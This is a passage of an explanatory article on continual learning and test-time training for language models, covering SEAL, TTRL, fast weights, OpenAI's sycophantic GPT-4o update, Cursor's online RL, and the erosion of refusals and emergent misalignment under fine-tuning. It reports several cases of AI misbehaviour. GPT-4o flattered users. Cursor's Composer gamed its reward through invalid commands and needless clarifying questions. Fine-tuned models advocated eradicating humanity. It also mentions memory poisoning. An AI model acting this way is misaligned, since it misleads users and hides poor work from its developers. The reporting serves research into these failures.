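A small set of examples may also fit more than one rule. Suppose the largest shape in all three pairs is red and turns blue. "Recolour the red shape" and "recolour the largest shape" both fit, and rotating the grids or consistently swapping colours doesn't rule out either one. If the new grid has a small red shape and a large green one, the model's answer depends on its existing bias towards one of the rules, and longer training may only make it more confident in that answer.

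Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly verbal reasoning tasks, giving an 8-billion-parameter model ten examples of each. Average accuracy rose from 50.5 per cent when the examples were in the prompt to 57.8 per cent when the model trained on them. But accuracy at evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent. The researchers suggest that this task needs step-by-step calculation and that pretraining had probably covered it already, though they leave open why some tasks gain more than others. Sharing one LoRA addition across all 27 tasks improved the results, unlike on ARC. The written instructions make these tasks easy to tell apart, and practice on one often helps with another.

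### SEAL, which keeps what it learns

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) presents SEAL, a method that aims to make lasting updates to a language model from new text. The model writes its own training material, called a self-edit. Given a passage, it lists facts that follow from the passage. In the inner loop, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on that list changes the model's weights through LoRA.

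The outer loop trains the model to write more useful lists. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five lists, and the researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each. They test the copies on questions about the passage without showing them the text. They then fine-tune the original model to write lists like the one that produced the highest-scoring copy for each passage, and repeat the process once.

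Zweiger and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after separate updates for each passage and after one update on all 200.

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passages only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passages and the untrained model's lists | 39.7 | 41.0 |
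| Passages and GPT-4.1's lists | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passages barely improved the model's answers. Training on lists of implications helped, and the outer loop added another 7.3 points for single passages but only 2.8 for 200 passages together. SEAL's lead over lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, was about seven questions in the first column, which could easily be due to chance.

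For ARC puzzles, a self-edit specifies the transformations, learning rate and number of passes for a round of test-time training. SEAL's self-edits led to a correct answer in 29 of 40 attempts (72.5 per cent), compared with 20 per cent before the outer loop. But the attempts covered only eight puzzles, and Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with well-chosen settings. Test-time training with the fixed settings of Akyürek and colleagues solved all eight.

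When the model kept its updates from a series of passages, its accuracy on earlier passages declined gradually but did not collapse. We would expect this because the reward tests only the current passage, so a self-edit that damages older knowledge scores as well as one that doesn't. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising losses on earlier tasks or restricting updates to unused directions, as AlphaEdit does.

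The outer loop also requires a lot of training. Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, and one round of 750 tests took about six hours on two high-end processors. The loop needs questions with known answers for every passage. The model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its prompt, but if it misread the passage, both the training material and the test could be wrong.

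### Rewards without an answer key

Many problems come with neither worked examples nor an answer key. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, has the model answer such a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Attempts that match it get a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

According to the paper, the trained model can exceed the original model's majority-vote accuracy and comes close to the accuracy of a model trained on the same questions with the true answers. This is possible because the model uses the same weights for every question, so training on one can improve its answers to others, and later votes come from the improved model.

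But if the most common answer is wrong, training strengthens it. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer half the time and the right answer 30 per cent of the time, and each round of training doubles the wrong answer's odds. After three rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 89 per cent of the time and the right one 7 per cent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round.

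Average accuracy can hide this damage. Suppose that on 60 per cent of questions the model initially gives the right answer in 50 per cent of attempts and that answer wins the vote, while the other 40 per cent of questions are like the example above. Three rounds raise the average accuracy of a single attempt from 42 to 56 per cent, but the model now almost never solves the other questions. If the right answer won the vote on fewer than 37.5 per cent of questions, the average would fall.

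Taking more votes removes only some of the errors. If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 55 per cent of the time, a majority vote is wrong 41 per cent of the time with 5 attempts and 21 per cent of the time with 65. But if the model prefers the wrong answer by the same margin, going from 5 attempts to 65 raises the error rate from 59 to 79 per cent. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate chance errors from wrong preferences and conclude that a wrong preference generally can't be detected from the model's own votes. Their method addresses chance errors by making more cautious updates when the vote is unreliable. It also uses a cache to reduce forgetting, since the model keeps its updates from one question to the next.

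*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement among attempts is strong, and also trains the model away from unlikely answers. This should reduce the noise from close votes, but it can't correct an error that most attempts share. The tool-verification method adds outside evidence that can overturn a popular answer.

Some problems allow a direct measurement of success. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes TTT-Discover, which uses RL to train a language model on a single unsolved problem while the model attempts it. For a program that runs on a graphics processor, the reward is 1 divided by the running time, and for a problem in biological data analysis it is 1 divided by the error. The paper claims that TTT-Discover, using an open model, set new records on almost all the problems attempted.

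Such a problem needs only one excellent solution, so the average reward is a poor measure of success. Suppose one approach always produces a program that runs in 10 milliseconds, while another fails 99 times in 100 but otherwise produces one that runs in 5. Ordinary RL would favour the first, although 100 attempts at the second have a 63 per cent chance of finding the faster program. The paper attributes part of its method's advantage over an earlier one to a learning objective and search procedure designed for discovery. The model doesn't need to perform well on any other problem, so forgetting matters little if the researchers discard the update afterwards.

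### Weights that change while reading

The methods above train the model in a separate stage before it gives its final answer, whereas fast weights change as the model reads. A standard language model compares each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes more computation as the text grows. A fast-weight layer instead stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory.

The simplest version is a matrix M that should return a value v when given a key k. For each new pair, the layer takes a gradient step on its squared recall error:

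new M = M + η(v − Mk)kᵀ

This is the same update as in the two-weight network, so it also causes interference. Suppose a text gives Ana's locker number as 7 and Ben's as 4. Ana's key is (1, 0), and Ben's is at 45 degrees to it. After a full step on Ana's sentence and then one on Ben's, the memory returns 4 for Ben but 6.3 instead of 7 for Ana.

Titans, a Google design, uses a small neural network as the memory instead of a single matrix and lets old contents fade to make room for new ones. If the memory keeps 99 per cent of its contents at each step, 37 per cent remains after 100 steps. End-to-end test-time training for long text replaces the recall task with ordinary next-token prediction. An earlier stage of training prepares the starting weights for later updates, and the model then updates some of them on the text it is reading. With either approach, resetting the updated weights before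 each text prevents one text from harming performance on the next, but also prevents the model from learning across texts.

Google's Nested Learning treats a model as a set of learning problems with different update speeds. Its prototype, Hope, builds on Titans and adds fast memory blocks that handle the immediate text and slower ones that hold more stable patterns. According to IBM, Google reported that Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer (the usual design for language models) and several alternatives, and scored higher on common-sense questions. Hope and Titans also beat some competing designs at finding a particular fact in a long text.

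Learning at a range of speeds can delay forgetting. In the one-weight model, with a step size of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the weight takes about 230 steps instead of 22 to lose 90 per cent of its old setting, but it still loses that setting unless the old data return.

Finding a fact in a long text also requires a different kind of memory than keeping old skills through months of updates. Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI systems at IBM, said Google's results don't resolve the problem of forgetting, but he thought spreading updates over several timescales could reduce interference with earlier learning.

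## A deployed assistant updated on what users do

The weights of an assistant such as ChatGPT don't normally change during a conversation, even if a user praises an answer. The developer changes them only between versions, but may train the next version on records of what users clicked, typed or accepted, then release it to everyone. Users sometimes approve of answers that do them no good, so training on their approval can make an assistant worse even if it forgets nothing.

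### From a click to new weights

The app records the user's request, the model's reply and what happened next, such as a thumbs-down or the deletion of suggested code. Engineers filter these records, for example by dropping sessions in which the software failed, and convert the rest into rewards for reinforcement learning (RL). If the new weights pass the company's tests, the company deploys them, and users' reactions become data for the next round.

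OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a slow version of this cycle. In the year after it launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, the company made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. For each update, engineers tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. The training began with supervised fine-tuning on good responses and continued with RL, using several rewards at once for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users.

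Before a release, the model went through automated tests, safety tests and conversations with expert testers. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing the results with those for the old one.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, instead deploys new weights several times a day. Frequent updates keep the training data on-policy, since the replies come from nearly the same weights that the company is training. They also leave only hours for testing. Less frequent releases give people time to look for problems that automated tests don't cover, although even with that time, OpenAI released a bad update in April 2025.

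### The flattering GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which reduced the problem quickly and required no training. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

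In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that the update had introduced an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

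For example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. Two changes each shift a fifth of the total weight from the main reward to approval. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. With both, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64, and RL starts to favour it.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither account includes a measured rate of flattery or an estimate of how much each change contributed, so the role of the thumbs reward is plausible but unproven.

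The automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version. That test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same signal that the update had added to the training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, the reward and the test will both be wrong in the same direction. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

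Timing made the signal worse, because a user can approve of a reply within seconds, but the harm from bad advice may appear weeks later, and the log may never record it. Shops that train models on purchases also get labels late, but a sale eventually shows up in their data.

The problem was the reward more than a loss of knowledge. OpenAI reported no drop in GPT-4o's knowledge, and the model had become better at earning the reward. Replaying old examples would have helped only if they had included responses that disagreed with users. OpenAI could fix the problem by restoring the old weights because it had kept them, but this also removed any improvements from the update.

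Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It planned to let volunteers try some versions early, give more weight to expert testers' judgment, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It also said it would revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction, which is a better target but much harder to measure than a click.

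### Cursor's updates every few hours

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains the model on these choices. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

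0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and jumps to other parts of the code.

Cursor's Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next step. The company reported that the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate.

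If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new one would make 790 in the same situations, and they would accept about 303. Programmers would get almost the same number of useful suggestions but reject 487 instead of 700, so the main benefit is fewer interruptions. Withholding 210 bad suggestions would alone raise the acceptance rate by 27 per cent, which is nearly all of the reported gain.

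Cursor measured these gains itself, and its post gives no margin of error. The post also doesn't compare frequent updates with a single round of training on the same amount of data, so it's unclear how much the two-hour cycle contributed.

By March 2026, Cursor was using a similar method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands to complete longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from user sessions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates all the weights and runs regression tests to check that the model hasn't become worse at earlier tasks. It releases the new version only if the results are good.

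In Cursor's own A/B test, Composer's edits survived in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response time fell by 10.3 per cent. These improvements are modest and, again, reported without margins of error. But whether an edit survives is a better signal than immediate approval, because a programmer who finds a fault later will probably remove the code.

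Composer also exploited gaps in its reward. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command. Suppose the model solves a hard task 20 per cent of the time, earning 1 for success and −1 for failure. A valid attempt then earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid command earns 0. Training discouraged failed attempts but not invalid commands, so the model issued more invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

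In another case, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward never penalised it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less often and changed the reward. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users expose such tricks sooner than a simulated test would. This is likely true when a trick interferes with a programmer's work, but GPT-4o's early users had liked the fault.

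### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests, but later training on harmless material can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass on widely used sets of ordinary instructions, then sent the models harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of those requests that got an answer GPT-4 judged harmful.

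| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | Llama-2-7b-Chat, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (instructions) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not tested | not tested | 0 | 18.8 |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Most harmful requests still got no harmful answer, but the increases were large for training that nobody intended to affect safety. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief on the same research, warned that a company could unknowingly weaken a model's safeguards by adapting the model to its own business.

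A likely reason is that instruction datasets contain many examples of doing what the user asks and few of refusing. The loss then does almost nothing to preserve refusals, just as the error on task B in the two-weight network contained no information about task A. A developer who trains on user approval should watch for the same imbalance, because people seldom give a refusal a thumbs-up.

The rates are from 2023 and are a poor guide to current models. But researchers still study the problem, and one group has measured how it grows as a model moves away from its starting point.

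### Safety and helpfulness against distance

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) used RL to train five models to refuse harmful requests while staying helpful on harmless ones. Four of the five were Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems with a range of settings, and plotted its safety and helpfulness scores against its KL divergence from the starting model.

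Both scores fell as the distance grew, though less in larger models. At a divergence of about 0.3 per token, helpfulness nearly collapsed in all the models. For example, a model reaches that divergence if, at every position, it initially gives two tokens a probability of 50 per cent each and later gives one of them 87 per cent.

In another test, on Mistral, most of 48 fine-tuning settings stayed between 0.02 and 0.3. Safety declined within this range too, so a fine-tuned model may still seem useful after it has become less safe.

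The usual advice is to protect old behaviour during the later training. Sabbaghi and colleagues instead change the earlier safety training so that the behaviour survives whatever comes next. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward of the model as it is. Their method, FRPO, maximises the lowest average reward that any later update could produce while staying within a KL budget ρ. When ρ is small, this is roughly the same as maximising

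average reward − √(2ρ × variance of the reward)

Suppose every reply from one model has a safety score of 0.8. Another model scores 1 on 85 per cent of its replies and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.85. The second model ranks higher under ordinary RL. But fine-tuning can make its bad replies more common, and with a budget of 0.02 its average could fall to about 0.77. The first model has no worse replies for fine-tuning to amplify, so its average stays at 0.8 and it ranks higher under FRPO.

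In tests on Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, models trained with FRPO kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on mathematics than models trained with ordinary GRPO. They also learned about as much mathematics. After fine-tuning, the FRPO version of Mistral scored 56.2 per cent on the problems and the GRPO version scored 55.5 per cent.

The method also protected a skill unrelated to safety. When a Qwen model that had learned mathematics was then trained on programming, its mathematics score fell from 73.0 to 42.3 per cent with GRPO, but only to 64.5 per cent with the best version of FRPO. Programming scores were almost identical, at 62.5 and 62.4. The six other versions of FRPO scored between 44.5 and 63.1 per cent in mathematics, so the benefit depends on how strongly the method penalises variable rewards.

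FRPO slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it, and an update that exceeds the budget can still do serious damage. The original developer also has to apply it before others fine-tune the model. Even so, it offers some protection when customers don't know that their harmless data could weaken refusals.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Besides weakening a model's refusals of harmful requests, fine-tuning can make it give harmful answers to ordinary questions. Jan Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, some of its answers to questions unrelated to programming advocated eradicating humanity.

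According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on similar insecure code presented as educational material. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change, and the apparent purpose of the examples seems to matter.

Later research found the effect with other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models after narrow fine-tuning on medical, financial and sports material. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of their answers were misaligned. But when Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open-weight models, they found consistent misalignment in only two, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

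Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data. Their score is

(rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

If a model's rate of deception rises from 0.60 to 0.77, the score is 0.17/0.40, or about 0.43. Averaged over all the behaviours and datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored near zero, so the bad answers caused the change, not fine-tuning in general.

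The extreme results may have other explanations. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general capability, and some of its wrong answers may reflect that loss. Qwen3.8-27B may look immune because LoRA fine-tuning altered the attention parts of only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

The usual short test, the eight questions that Betley's team used, can miss the problem. On those questions, models trained on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of zero, although their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18. A company that checks an update with a few general questions could therefore approve a model that has become worse in a specific way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites research in which three remedies used in practice reduced misalignment, but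 some of it reappeared in certain contexts, including harmless ones.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that bad answers on different subjects share a few directions inside the model, as if they belonged to one character. Training on one kind of bad answer would then strengthen the others. This resembles interference in the two-weight network, except that the change spreads to prompts that seem unrelated.

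Most of these experiments used examples chosen to be bad, whereas an assistant learns from mixed and mostly harmless feedback, so they don't show that user feedback causes emergent misalignment. But Domingues and colleagues cite 2025 studies in which models that learned to exploit their rewards in RL also became misaligned more broadly. Composer's invalid commands were a small case of such exploitation. Cursor reported no wider change in Composer's behavior, though its post doesn't describe any test designed to find one.

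### Does an assistant need to keep learning?

People who agree about these risks still disagree about whether assistants need lasting weight updates. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports the main positions. In June 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that language models' inability to learn continually was a major obstacle to general intelligence and would remain one for years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and now head of Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. On this view, an employee becomes more useful by building on months of small lessons, while a model with frozen weights can only reread its notes.

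Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In Transformer's account, neither man offered a public demonstration, and both work for a company that would benefit from a solution.

Others doubt that a separate solution is necessary. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 gives their view some support. It kept notes while playing the unfamiliar games and got the leading score.

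Composer fulfils part of Douglas's prediction, since its weights have changed several times a day in response to real work. But every user receives the same weights, and the reported gains are small. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say they are still exploring how to adapt the model to particular organisations. The published tests of Google's Titans and Hope don't cover months of use. These results show that frequent updating is practical, but they don't demonstrate the steady improvement at one job that Patel had in mind.

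The strongest argument for external memory is that people can inspect it. If an assistant stores the note "prefers aisle seats", its user can see when the assistant wrote it and can correct or delete it. Nobody can find the same preference among weights updated on billions of tokens. A bad note also normally affects only one user, whereas GPT-4o's flattery reached everyone within two days. Transformer points out that letting each user's feedback change shared weights would also allow malicious users to teach the model racism.

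In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents that keep information between sessions. They agree that such agents can adapt without weight updates, but describe several problems with stored information. An old note can override newer evidence, one person's private details can reach another person, and an attacker can plant a false note that has no effect until much later. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

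Inspection also works only if the system keeps the right records. Suppose an agent condenses a hundred conversations into a summary, and the user then deletes one of the conversations. Unless the system recorded which conversations the summary drew on, the deleted information may remain in the summary. Ding and colleagues found that researchers had paid much more attention to storing and retrieving information than to correcting or removing it, and that the ability to roll back a mistake was the rarest. OpenAI could undo its update by restoring one earlier set of weights, but restoring an agent's old notes won't cancel a purchase the agent has already made because of a false note.
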